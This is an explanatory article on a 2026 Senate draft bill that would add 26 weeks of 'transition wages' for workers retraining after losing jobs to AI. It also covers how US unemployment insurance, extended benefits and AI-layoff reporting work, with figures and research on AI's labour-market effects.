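# Senator Wyden's proposal for 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefits for workers retraining after losing jobs to AI

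## How unemployment insurance works and why benefits usually end at 26 weeks

The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act is a draft bill in the United States Senate. Part of it would pay workers who lose their jobs to artificial intelligence (AI) up to 26 weeks of income, on top of ordinary unemployment insurance, while they learn new skills. The senators behind the bill call these payments "transition wages". Ron Wyden of Oregon released the text on 23 October 2026 with Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren.

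Unemployment insurance is the joint federal and state system that pays part of a worker's lost wages for a limited time after a layoff. Congress created it in the Social Security Act of 1935, and about 5.4 million people began drawing benefits in fiscal year 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026), the system's two main aims are to replace some of the pay of people who lose work involuntarily and to steady the economy in recessions, when benefit payments rise and tax receipts fall. Retraining is not among its aims, and the system was not designed to handle large, prolonged disruptions of the labor market, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington research group Equitable Growth.

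### Who runs the system and who pays for it

Each state has its own unemployment insurance programme, as do the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands, making 53 in all. Congress sets which kinds of job the programmes must cover, some minimum features of state taxes, and the conditions for extra weeks of benefits in economic downturns. Within these rules, the states decide who qualifies, how much they get and for how long.

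Employers pay two payroll taxes for unemployment insurance. The federal tax is 6.0% of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual earnings, but a credit normally reduces it to 0.6%, or at most $42 per worker per year. The federal tax pays for administration, state employment offices, loans to states that run short, and half the cost of extended benefits. State taxes pay for the regular benefits and raised an estimated $43.7 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with $7.2 billion from the federal tax.

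Each state sets its own tax rates and decides how much of a worker's pay to tax. Florida and California tax only the first $7,000, the federal minimum, while Washington taxes the first $78,200. Within a state, an employer's rate depends on how much its former workers have drawn in benefits, which is called experience rating. A firm that lays off many people generally pays more afterwards, up to a ceiling, so employers have a direct interest in how many weeks of benefits their state pays.

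The state taxes go into accounts at the U.S. Treasury, one per state, and the states try to build up reserves in good years. These trust funds held $75.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report* (2026). The department's minimum standard is that a state should hold enough to pay a year of benefits at the average cost of its three most expensive years in the past twenty, with reserves and costs both measured as a share of total wages. On 1 January 2026, 18 states met that standard, down from 31 before the pandemic.

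A state that empties its fund can borrow from the federal government. California owed $21.4 billion at the start of 2026 and $18.7 billion at the end of June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026). If a state takes more than about two years to repay, its employers start to lose the federal credit. California's employers owed 1.8% for 2025, or up to $126 per worker, while employers in most of the country owed $42. Few states can easily afford to lengthen benefits with their own money.

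### A claim, step by step

To qualify for unemployment benefits, a worker must have earned enough during a base period. This is typically the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters before the job loss, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026). For someone who lost a job in December 2026, the base period would usually be July 2025 to June 2026. Florida, for instance, requires total wages of at least $3,400, earned in two quarters, and the total must be at least one and a half times the wages from the worker's highest-earning quarter.

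The worker must also have lost the job through no fault of their own. States usually deny benefits to people who quit without good cause or were fired for misconduct. Otherwise, the reason for a layoff doesn't affect a regular claim. A translator replaced by software and a cashier whose shop closed go through the same process.

The weekly benefit amount is what a claimant receives for a full week without work. Many states pay 1/26 of the wages from the best quarter of the base period, which is half the average weekly wage for that quarter because a quarter has 13 weeks. Every state also sets a maximum, which often determines the payment for well-paid workers. In January 2026 the maximums ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington, excluding allowances for dependants, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026).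 Florida's maximum is $275, so a worker there who earned $550 a week and one who earned $5,500 a week receive the same payment.

The replacement rate is the weekly benefit as a share of the worker's former weekly wage. It is 50% for the first Floridian and 5% for the second.

Then the state sets the number of weeks. Nine programmes, New York's and Illinois's among them, give 26 weeks to everyone who qualifies. Most of the others limit total payments to some share of base-period wages, often a third:

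weeks = the smaller of 26 and (share × base-period wages ÷ weekly benefit amount)

The Century Foundation, a think tank, gives an example from Nebraska, which limits total benefits to a third of a worker's earnings. A worker who earned $400 a week for 30 weeks, or $12,000 in all, can receive at most $4,000. At $200 a week, that lasts 20 weeks, even though Nebraska's maximum is 26. Someone who had worked the whole year at the same wage would get the full 26 weeks. The formula mostly shortens benefits for people with irregular work.

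To keep receiving benefits, a claimant must be able to work, available for work and actively looking for it. States define what counts as looking. Michigan, for example, has required claimants to report at least three work searches a week since 19 July 2026, according to the state's *Updates to the MES Act are now in effect*.

### The same worker in Florida and New Jersey

Suppose a worker with no dependants earned $1,500 a week all year, which comes to $19,500 a quarter and $78,000 in total. The employer then cuts the job, and the worker finds nothing for at least six months. Under the rules in force in January 2026, the worker's unemployment benefits depend heavily on the state.

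| | Florida | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1/26 of best-quarter wages | 60% of average weekly wage |
| Result of the formula | $750 | $900 |
| State maximum | $275 | $905 |
| Weekly payment | $275 | $900 |
| Replacement rate | 18% | 60% |
| Weeks | 12 | 26 |
| Total | $3,300 | $23,400 |

The worker in New Jersey receives seven times as much as the worker in Florida. Each loses $39,000 in wages over 26 weeks, of which New Jersey replaces 60% and Florida about 8%. Federal income tax applies to both workers' benefits. Most of the gap comes from Florida's low maximum benefit and 12-week limit. Without the maximum, Florida's formula would have produced $750 a week.

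This gap would continue during any extra weeks paid at the state's own rate. The October bill would also set new minimum standards for state benefits.

### What claimants receive on average, and who receives nothing

The average weekly unemployment benefit nationwide was $492.33 in the 12 months to July 2026, and the average claimant drew benefits for 15.88 weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Median full-time pay was $1,251 a week in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data cited in DWM's *USBLS Announces Unemployment and Wage Rates* (2026). The average benefit was therefore about 39% of median full-time pay. This is only a rough guide to the share of lost wages that benefits replace, because claimants are not a cross-section of full-time workers. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which studies public finances, puts that share between 30% and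 50% across states.

Under an old guideline, unemployment benefits should replace at least half of a worker's wage for six months, and each state's maximum benefit should be at least two-thirds of the state's average wage. Congress never put this guideline into law (National Academy of Social Insurance, 2020). The academy's *Benefit Adequacy and Recipiency Report* (2023) found that only one state and one other jurisdiction had a maximum above the recommended level.

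Most unemployed people receive no benefits. Continued claims equaled 1.06% of the labor force in June 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Unemployment Claims and the CLF*, while the unemployment rate was 4.2%. That implies that about one unemployed person in four was receiving benefits. The share varies widely by state. It was below 15% in 12 states and above 30% in 10, according to the academy's 2023 report.

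Some of the other three-quarters have used up their weeks, some never apply, and many do not qualify. State payroll taxes cover traditional employees, so the system generally leaves out the self-employed, including freelancers and gig workers. There were an estimated 16.5 million of them in 2025, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. The system also leaves out nearly all first-time jobseekers, who have no base-period wages, and many part-time workers, who earned too little. Congress covered some of these people during the pandemic, at a cost of $131.8 billion, but that programme expired in September 2021. A graduate who cannot find a first job because employers now use AI for junior work would have no regular claim to extend.

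### Where the 26 weeks came from

*The Duration of Benefits* (Woodbury and Rubin, 1997) traces the 26-week limit to financing and politics. No federal law sets it, and nobody calculated it from how long it takes to change occupation. In 1935, actuaries estimated that a 3% payroll tax could finance only 12 to 15 weeks of benefits, and most states began with about 15. They based this on Depression-level unemployment, which did not return, so states could later afford more weeks. Large industrial employers had accepted the tax partly because benefits would keep workers on temporary layoff available for recall, which favored insurance for short gaps between jobs.

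By 1950 the Labor Department was arguing that benefits should be time-limited because the programme was for people between jobs, and that the long-term unemployed needed retraining, help with job search or relocation instead. It also proposed that benefits last long enough that, even in a recession, no more than 25% of recipients would exhaust their regular benefits before finding work. In 1962 it recommended at least 26 weeks of benefits for every eligible claimant.

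Woodbury and Rubin think the case for the limit is circular. The system handles short spells of unemployment well, and its defenders conclude that short spells must be its purpose. I think that criticism is fair, but it does not show that a longer limit would be better.

 Research on whether longer benefits delay a return to work bears on that separately.

The Kennedy and Johnson administrations proposed adding 13 weeks to the usual 26 for people with long work records, whether or not unemployment was high, but Congress took no action. In 1970 Congress instead created extended benefits, which add weeks only when unemployment is high. The federal government pays half the cost. After that, states had little reason to pay for long regular benefits themselves. The number of states paying more than 26 weeks fell from twelve in 1979 to two by 1989.

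The norm has since weakened from the other side. All 53 programmes still paid up to 26 weeks at the start of 2011, and states began cutting that year, according to NELP's *Why Every State Should Pay 26 Weeks of UI Benefits*, from a group that campaigns for workers' rights. Sixteen states now pay fewer, by the count in the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*. In the Labor Department's January 2026 list, the most a claimant can get is:

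- 12 weeks in Arkansas and Florida
- 14 in Alabama
- 16 in Iowa, Kansas and Oklahoma
- 20 in Louisiana, Missouri, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee
- 24 in Arizona, Kentucky and Montana

Georgia and Idaho offer up to 26 weeks of benefits, but the number depends partly on the state's unemployment rate. Some of the states in the list also offer fewer weeks than their maximum when unemployment is low. Only Massachusetts offers more than 26 weeks, with a maximum of 30.

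By the department's own 1950 test, benefits are now too short. The exhaustion rate was 36.24% in the 12 months to July 2026. It fluctuates (it was 39.80% in the 12 months to March), but it is far above 25% even with unemployment at 4.2%. In 1957, when unemployment was also 4.2%, the exhaustion rate was 22.7%, according to Woodbury and Rubin's figures.

### Extended benefits

A worker who uses up regular benefits may get more weeks, called extended benefits, if the state's unemployment has passed a set level. The weekly amount stays the same. The rules use two measures of unemployment. The insured unemployment rate counts people claiming benefits, and the total unemployment rate counts everyone who is out of work and looking for a job.

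Every state must pay up to 13 more weeks of benefits when its insured unemployment rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. States may also adopt looser triggers. One adds up to 13 weeks when the total unemployment rate reaches 6.5%, or up to 20 when it reaches 8%, provided the rate is at least 110% of its level in either of the previous two years. When a state falls below its trigger, the extra payments stop at once for everyone, including people who have not used all their extra weeks.

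No state has paid extended benefits for any week of unemployment since April 2022. In August 2026, the national insured unemployment rate was 1.2%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026). Even the highest total unemployment rate in the country, the District of Columbia's, was 6% in June. The Congressional Budget Office's *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2026) projects $105 million in extended benefits in fiscal 2026, compared with $43.4 billion in regular benefits.

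In deep recessions, Congress has usually added temporary programmes as well, doing so nine times between 1958 and 2020. Both responses depend on overall unemployment. If AI eliminates jobs in a few occupations while the rest of the economy keeps hiring, those workers can run out of benefits with unemployment still well below any level that would trigger more weeks.

### Training while on benefits

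Taking a full-time course conflicts with a claimant's duty to look for work. Congress addressed this in the federal unemployment tax law, which bars states from denying benefits for any week because the claimant is in training that the state agency has approved. States also may not deny benefits for those weeks by applying their rules on availability, job search or refusing work.

States decide which training to approve. The Labor Department's *Conformity Requirements for State UC Laws* gives examples of reasonable criteria: the claimant's skills are obsolete or local openings are scarce, the claimant has aptitudes that a short course could build on, and the new occupation has substantial and recurring demand. A state may ask for proof of attendance and progress, but it may not require the course to be in the state. Most states limit approval to technical, vocational or basic education, which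 excludes regularly enrolled college students.

The rule removes the search requirement but adds no weeks of benefits, although a few states pay for more out of their own funds. In other states, a claimant who starts an approved nine-month course in the fourth week of a claim runs out of benefits about four months before the course ends if the state's limit is 26 weeks, or about seven months before if the limit is 12 weeks.

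## The October 2026 bill and its retraining benefit

Transition wages would cover the months when workers in approved training now have no income. For the claimant on the nine-month course, 26 more weeks would cover the whole gap in a state that pays 26 weeks of regular benefits. In a state that pays only 12 weeks, the same worker's benefits would still run out about a month before the course ended. The bill would also lengthen regular benefits in those states, so its retraining benefit makes most sense alongside its other parts.

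### What Title III would create

The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* has five titles. Title III, "Transition Wages for Retraining", contains a transition wage programme (section 301) and a transition scholarship pilot (section 302). The other titles cover regular benefits, extended benefits, a jobseeker allowance, and how unemployment benefits count towards the earned income credit, a tax credit for low-paid workers.

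Transition wages are for workers "displaced by AI disruption" who pursue education and retraining for higher-paying jobs, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Blake (2026), in the Newsweek report *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, describes the same workers as people who lost jobs to "technological change". This description covers a wider group, including cashiers replaced by self-checkout machines, who probably did not lose their jobs to AI.

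Neither account gives the legal definition of displacement or names who would apply it. An employer, a state agency and the U.S. Department of Labor could disagree about whether AI caused a particular layoff, because that is hard to prove.

Blake reports that eligible workers could receive up to 26 additional weeks of support while retraining. Neither she nor the committee says how much these transition wages would pay per week. They could match a worker's regular unemployment benefits, as extended benefits do.

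They also leave out which courses would count and what progress a worker would have to show. The committee mentions "education" as well as retraining, and education could include college, but a programme that relied on the states' current rules for approved training would exclude many degree courses.

The two accounts also do not name the agency that would run the programme or give a starting date. On the same day, Wyden released a companion proposal to tax data centers and use the money for worker assistance.

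The scholarship pilot would help pay tuition for workers in job-training programmes, according to Roll Call coverage cited by Blake. The bill separates the scholarships from the wage programme, which is not a pilot, so a worker might qualify for transition wages and still have to find the money for tuition. Blake does not say how large the scholarships would be or how many workers would receive them.

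### Three different durations in the press

News reports on the bill gave three durations, which are easy to confuse:

| Reported duration | What it describes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 26 more weeks | Transition wages | The worker is retraining after losing a job to AI |
| Up to two years | Income support during retraining | Not explained in Blake's report |
| 52 weeks | Benefits in a weak labor market | Unemployment reaches 8.5% |

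The 52 weeks of benefits come from Title II, which would change extended benefits. They depend on the unemployment rate, and workers would not need to be in training to receive them. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), the bill would "double" benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. Blake also compares the 52 weeks with today's 26, so both sources imply that the 52 weeks include the regular 26.

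They probably do not. Title II has the same ten section headings, in the same order, as the extended benefits title of Wyden's previous reform bill, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* of 2025. That bill also has a 52-week tier that starts at 8.5% unemployment, and its text puts those weeks in an extended benefits account, which a worker draws on after using up regular benefits. The account would grow with the average unemployment rate over three months, measured either in the worker's state or nationally:

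| Unemployment rate | Extended weeks | Total with 26 regular weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5.5% | 0 | 26 |
| 5.5% to just under 6.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% to just under 7.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% to just under 8.5% | 39 | 65 |
| 8.5% or more | 52 | 78 |

On this scale, workers can get a total of 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 6.5%. If the 2026 bill offered a total of only 52 weeks at 8.5%, it would be much less generous than the bill it is supposed to expand.

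The 2025 text has another trigger, meant for the early stage of a recession. Extended benefits would start in every state once the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. If the lowest level was 4.2%, for example, benefits would start at 4.7%. This trigger would provide 13 weeks on its own. If the rate was also at least 5.5%, it would add 13 weeks to the amounts in the table, for a maximum of 65 extended weeks.

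Several smaller changes in the 2025 Senate bill would make extended benefits more dependable:

- The federal government would pay the whole cost, where it now pays half.
- Workers could keep drawing the weeks left in their accounts for up to six months after their state fell below its trigger, instead of losing them at once.
- States with short regular benefits would no longer have short extended benefits as well. Current law limits the basic extension to half of a worker's regular benefits or 13 weeks' worth, whichever is less, so a worker with 12 regular weeks gets at most six more. The 2025 text would change "least" to "greatest", which would give that worker 13.

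Blake takes the two-year figure from Roll Call and does not reconcile it with the 26 weeks. It may be a sum of benefits. When unemployment is at least 8.5%, a worker might receive 26 weeks of regular benefits, 52 of extended benefits and 26 of transition wages, for a total of 104 weeks. But this leaves out the extra 13 weeks from the recession trigger, and Roll Call may have meant a separate limit in Title III.

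With unemployment at 4.2% and no extended benefits, regular benefits and 26 weeks of transition wages would together last one year. That would cover many certificate courses but only about half of a two-year college degree.

### The minimum standards for regular benefits

Title I of the Senate draft would set national minimums for the regular unemployment benefits that workers receive before any transition wages.

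Section 101 would require at least 26 weeks of benefits for everyone who qualifies. States could still use a formula to set the number of weeks, but it could not go below 26. Of the 53 programmes, 44 would have to lengthen benefits for at least some people.

Section 102 would raise the weekly benefit amount. States would have to pay at least 75% of the worker's average weekly earnings in the best quarter of the base period, up to the state maximum:

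weekly benefit = the smaller of the state maximum and (75% × best-quarter earnings ÷ 13)

Many states now pay 50%. For the Nebraska worker who earned $400 a week for 30 weeks, the weekly benefit would rise from $200 to $300. With the 26-week minimum, the most the worker could collect would rise from $4,000 to $7,800.

Section 103 would raise each state's maximum weekly benefit to at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage, the old guideline that Congress never put into law. The Secretary of Labor would determine the average wage as of 1 October each year, which would set the lowest maximum a state could use for claims that start in the following calendar year.

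The maximum would still limit benefits for a large group of workers. Two-thirds of the average wage equals 75% of a wage that is eight-ninths of the average. Anyone who earned more than eight-ninths of the state's average wage would therefore get less than 75% of their former pay, unless the state chose a higher maximum. With an average wage of $1,400 a week, that point is $1,244. The table compares Florida's current payments with the bill's minimums in a state with that average wage:

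| Former weekly wage | Florida now | Bill's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | $275 (46%) | $450 (75%) |
| $1,500 | $275 (18%) | $933 (62%) |
| $3,000 | $275 (9%) | $933 (31%) |

A software developer earning $3,000 a week would receive more than three times as much in benefits as today, but would still lose over two-thirds of their pay while unemployed.

The draft would enforce these standards through the federal unemployment tax, by adding them to the conditions a state's law must meet for its employers to receive the federal tax credit. Without the credit, an employer would owe up to $420 a year per worker instead of the usual $42. States would have until 1 January 2028 to comply, and the new rules would apply sooner in any state that changed its law earlier.

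The three sections provide no federal money for the higher benefits, so employers in Florida would pay most of the cost of raising benefits there. The lack of federal money is a serious practical problem for the many states with low reserves.

### Part-time work and recent earnings

Another change in Title I could help people who study while claiming regular benefits. Section 104 would stop states from refusing benefits to people solely because they want part-time work. A claimant would have to seek at least 20 hours of work a week, or half their usual hours if that is less. Someone who used to work 30 hours a week could look for a 15-hour job and take a course in the remaining time.

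The same section would let claimants keep more of their benefits when they work part-time. States would have to ignore earnings up to one-third of the weekly benefit amount. If a claimant with a weekly benefit of $900 earned $400 in a week from a part-time job, the state would ignore the first $300. If it deducted the other $100 in full, the claimant would receive $800 in benefits and have $1,200 in all.

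Section 105 would make the base period more recent. For someone who lost a job in December 2026, states would have to count earnings from July to September 2026, at least if the worker would not otherwise qualify. People who could not qualify because of illness or unpaid medical, parental or caregiving leave could also have at least four earlier quarters counted.

Other sections of Title I cover dependants' allowances, the unpaid "waiting week" at the start of many claims, and the reasons for leaving a job that don't disqualify people from benefits.

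### What one worker could receive

Take the same worker as in the earlier comparison of Florida and New Jersey, who earned $1,500 a week, or $19,500 in the best quarter. The 75% formula gives $1,125 a week:

75% × $19,500 ÷ 13 = $1,125

If the state's average wage is $1,400 a week, the bill requires a maximum of at least $933. The worker would receive $933 if the state set its maximum at that level.

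The next table adds 26 weeks of transition wages at the same weekly amount as regular benefits, an assumption that neither the Finance Committee nor Blake confirms. The first two columns show what would happen if Congress created transition wages but left the states' regular benefits as they were in January 2026.

| | Florida's current rules | New Jersey's current rules | Bill's minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
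| Weekly benefit | $275 | $900 | $933 |
| Regular weeks | 12 | 26 | 26 |
| Regular total | $3,300 | $23,400 | $24,258 |
| 26 weeks of transition wages | $7,150 | $23,400 | $24,258 |
| Combined total | $10,450 | $46,800 | $48,516 |

Transition wages alone would do little to help the Florida worker afford a long course, because few people who were earning $1,500 a week could pay their rent and other bills on $275. Most of the increase in the worker's total benefits, from $3,300 to $48,516, would come from the minimum standards. In New Jersey, where regular benefits are already close to the proposed minimums, nearly all the gain would come from the extra 26 weeks.

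If transition wages matched a state's regular weekly benefit and began before the state raised that benefit, some workers would start retraining at the old rate.

### The jobseeker allowance

Title IV would create a payment for people whom regular unemployment insurance doesn't cover, including gig workers. The Senate Finance Committee's announcement does not say how much the payment would be or how many weeks it would last.

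The announcement is also unclear about whether someone on the allowance could later receive transition wages. Many people whose work AI can do, such as translators and illustrators, are freelancers. If transition wages were available only after a regular claim, a translator on a company's payroll could be paid while retraining, but a freelancer who had lost the same work could not.

### What is new since the 2025 bill

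Wyden has proposed most of these changes before. In October 2023, he, Senator Michael Bennet and Representative Don Beyer of Virginia introduced a bill to raise benefits, reduce differences between states, create a permanent benefit for self-employed workers, and link extra weeks to economic conditions, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023). The two senators reintroduced their reform in July 2025, and Beyer introduced a matching House bill, according to Bennet's office.

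The 2026 draft has 33 sections after its opening one, and 29 of them have the same headings as sections of the 2025 Senate bill. The minimums for weeks, weekly benefits and state maximums are the same in both bills. The four additions are:

- the transition wage programme
- the transition scholarship pilot
- a section on suitable work, meaning the kinds of job that a claimant may not turn down
- the change to the earned income credit

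The new bill also moves the deadline for the minimum standards from January 2027 to January 2028. It is mainly a general reform of unemployment insurance, to which the senators have added a retraining benefit for workers displaced by AI.

The sponsors have changed too. Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was not an original sponsor of the 2025 bill but is sponsoring the new one. Jack Reed, Bernie Sanders, John Fetterman and Cory Booker sponsored the earlier bill but are not listed on the October draft. The committee did not mention a House version when it announced the draft.

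### The case for the bill and the objections

Wyden argues that Congress should fix unemployment insurance before the next economic crisis. He calls the current system "brittle and out of date" and describes the bill as a first step, according to the Senate Finance Committee. Three organizations have endorsed the bill: the National Employment Law Project, which has long campaigned for 26 weeks of benefits in every state; the Economic Security Project, which supports guaranteed income; and Employ America, which promotes full employment.

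The argument for transition wages in particular is that learning a new occupation takes longer than finding another job in the old one. Michael Ryan, a personal finance writer whom Blake interviewed, said extra income could keep families from draining their retirement savings, going into debt or taking much lower-paid work. This argument is plausible for workers whose skills have lost much of their value, but weaker for those who could soon find similar work with another employer, because they would give up months of wages to take a long course.

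Blake also notes that AI has not yet caused widespread unemployment, and that the job cuts linked to it are mostly in technology. This weakens the case for acting quickly on Title III more than the case for the rest of the bill, because higher regular benefits would help workers who lose jobs in an ordinary recession even if AI eliminates few jobs. Public concern is already high, with nearly 80% of Americans saying in an October Associated Press-NORC poll that protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important.

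The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason, not just AI. Most of the Senate bill takes that approach, but eligibility for the retraining benefit depends on why the worker lost the job. Two people could lose similar jobs in the same month and need the same course, yet only the one displaced by AI would qualify for transition wages.

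Another limit is that many workers never claim benefits. According to Equitable Growth, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2022 that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied. Confusion about the rules and complicated applications were among the reasons. A new benefit with its own displacement test and training rules could worsen both problems unless the agencies made it easy to move from existing benefits to the new one.

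Blake's report quotes no opponents of the bill, but the 2025 version gives a clearer idea of the likely objections. It would move major costs and administrative work to the federal government and affect state agencies and employers, according to a summary on the legislation-tracking site congress.wiki (2025). The new minimums would also override the choice of states such as Florida to have low benefits and low payroll taxes. Supporters see the resulting gaps between states as a fault in the system. Bennet complained in 2025 of a "patchwork of outdated state systems", according to his office.

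### Where the bill stands

The first page of the October text has the usual wording about a bill being introduced and sent to a committee, but the bill number and the committee's name are blank. Some news reports said Wyden had introduced the bill, while the Senate Finance Committee called it draft legislation.

Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, but Republicans control it, and Blake expected the bill to have little chance there without bipartisan support. The version introduced on 16 July 2025 made no progress, according to congress.wiki. The 2023 version did not become law either, although Democrats held the Senate and Wyden chaired the committee at the time.

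In November 2026, voters chose the members of the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The party with the Senate majority picks the chair of the Finance Committee, who largely decides which bills it considers. A chair who supports the bill could give it a hearing and a committee vote. Even then, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and a majority in the House, and President Trump could veto the bill. It would almost certainly need Republican votes whichever party is in control.

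The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, so the senators would have to reintroduce the proposal in the new Congress, where it would receive a new number and start again in committee.

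## Deciding whether a job was lost to AI

Title III would pay transition wages only to workers who lost their jobs to AI, so someone would have to decide which workers did. Regular unemployment insurance has no cause test, meaning a rule that pays a benefit only to workers who lost their jobs for a specified reason. New York was the first state to ask employers whether automation contributed to their layoffs, but the answers so far would not help decide whom to pay.

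### New York's layoff notices

New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires employers to notify the state at least 90 days before a mass layoff or plant closure. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state labor department to collect more information from these notices, according to the National Law Review. The department added a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation" as a reason for the cuts. Employers who tick it then choose the technology, such as AI or robots, from a second menu, according to Entrepreneur.

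Giella reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) that no notice cited AI in the year after the change. Yet New York employers announced 19,756 job cuts in November 2025 alone, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), a monthly count from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

According to the National Law Review, either AI isn't contributing to mass layoffs in New York or employers aren't reporting it. The form alone can't show which is true. But under-reporting is the more likely reason for a figure of exactly zero, because employers across the country blamed AI for tens of thousands of job cuts in their own announcements in 2025.

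Nobody has defined when a layoff counts as caused by AI. If a company installs an AI system in March and lays off staff in September after a bad summer, its lawyers can defend either saying that AI caused the layoffs or saying that it didn't. Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney whom Giella interviewed about New York's checkbox for AI-related layoffs, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". He also thought it unclear whether employers have to answer, although *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) calls the checkbox mandatory. An employer gains nothing by ticking it and may attract bad publicity.

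Many job losses also never appear on the form. The law covers large events, such as the layoff of 250 or more full-time employees within 30 days, so a company that lays off ten translators or stops hiring would not normally file a notice. Salesforce, for example, told CFO Dive that it no longer needed to refill support engineer posts because its AI agents had reduced the number of cases, and that it had moved hundreds of employees to other work.

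New York's legislature has since passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would fill some of these gaps. Publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report each year how many workers they displaced because of AI, how many hours they cut or added, how many jobs they created, and which posts they chose not to refill. The bill was waiting for Hochul's signature in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

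California will instead require employers, starting in July 2027, to include extra information in their layoff notices when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026. It keeps the existing size thresholds and penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so it also won't cover small layoffs. But the notice goes to the employees, who could later show it to a benefits office as evidence.

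### The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act

In 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the U.S. Department of Labor, which would compile them into a public report. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. One of them, Sara Jacobs, said it would produce data on layoffs, changes in hiring, retraining and the risk of displacement, according to Giella.

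Data on hiring would improve on New York's checkbox, but the bill would still depend on employers' judgement of what AI had caused. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. The bill is also meant to gather statistics, so a company could report 300 AI-related layoffs without identifying the workers. A state agency deciding a person's claim needs information about that person.

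### How many jobs AI has cost

Nobody has a reliable total of jobs lost to AI. The most quoted figure comes from the reasons employers give when they announce job cuts. The Challenger firm counted 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, which was 21% of all announced cuts. The count for the same period of 2025 was 54,694. In November 2026 alone, AI's share was 28%, or roughly 21,000 of 75,321 cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Technology firms, insurers and makers of consumer products were among the companies that blamed AI that month.

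Employers announced 692,510 job cuts for all reasons in those 11 months, 41% fewer than a year earlier, so AI's share grew partly because cuts for other reasons fell.

Announced cuts are plans, and some will take years. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and it may be able to do this partly by not replacing people who leave. Employers also choose which reason to give. A chief executive may prefer to blame automation rather than weak sales when talking to investors, but has no such motive when filling in a government form. That could explain why employers cite AI for a fifth of announced cuts nationally but in none of New York's notices.

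Official employment data don't record whether a job was lost to AI. They count people who are working and people who are looking for work, and neither count suggests mass displacement. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November 2026 while unemployment fell to 4.0%. The jobs figure is net, so a job that AI creates cancels out one that it removes. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturing add 13,000 jobs that month. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The labor force shrank by a million over the year, but that alone isn't strong evidence that AI was the cause.

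A 14 October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a research center, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Other researchers have looked for effects too small to show up in national totals. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or assist with, and compare workers in more and less exposed occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) does this with payroll records through September 2025 from ADP, which processes pay for many employers. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell 16% relative to other occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

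That doesn't mean 16% of those young workers lost a job. If employment in less exposed occupations grew by 10%, a 16% relative decline would leave employment in exposed occupations about 8% below where it started, and employers could cause that drop by hiring fewer people. The Dallas Fed found that the decline came mostly from fewer young people moving straight into exposed jobs from outside the labor force, rather than from layoffs.

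*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, not losing jobs at a faster rate.

How much AI has weakened the job market is still disputed. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural*, found that workers less exposed to AI accounted for about half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023, and they call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor. Unemployment risk in exposed occupations also began to rise in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so something else must have caused at least the start of that rise.

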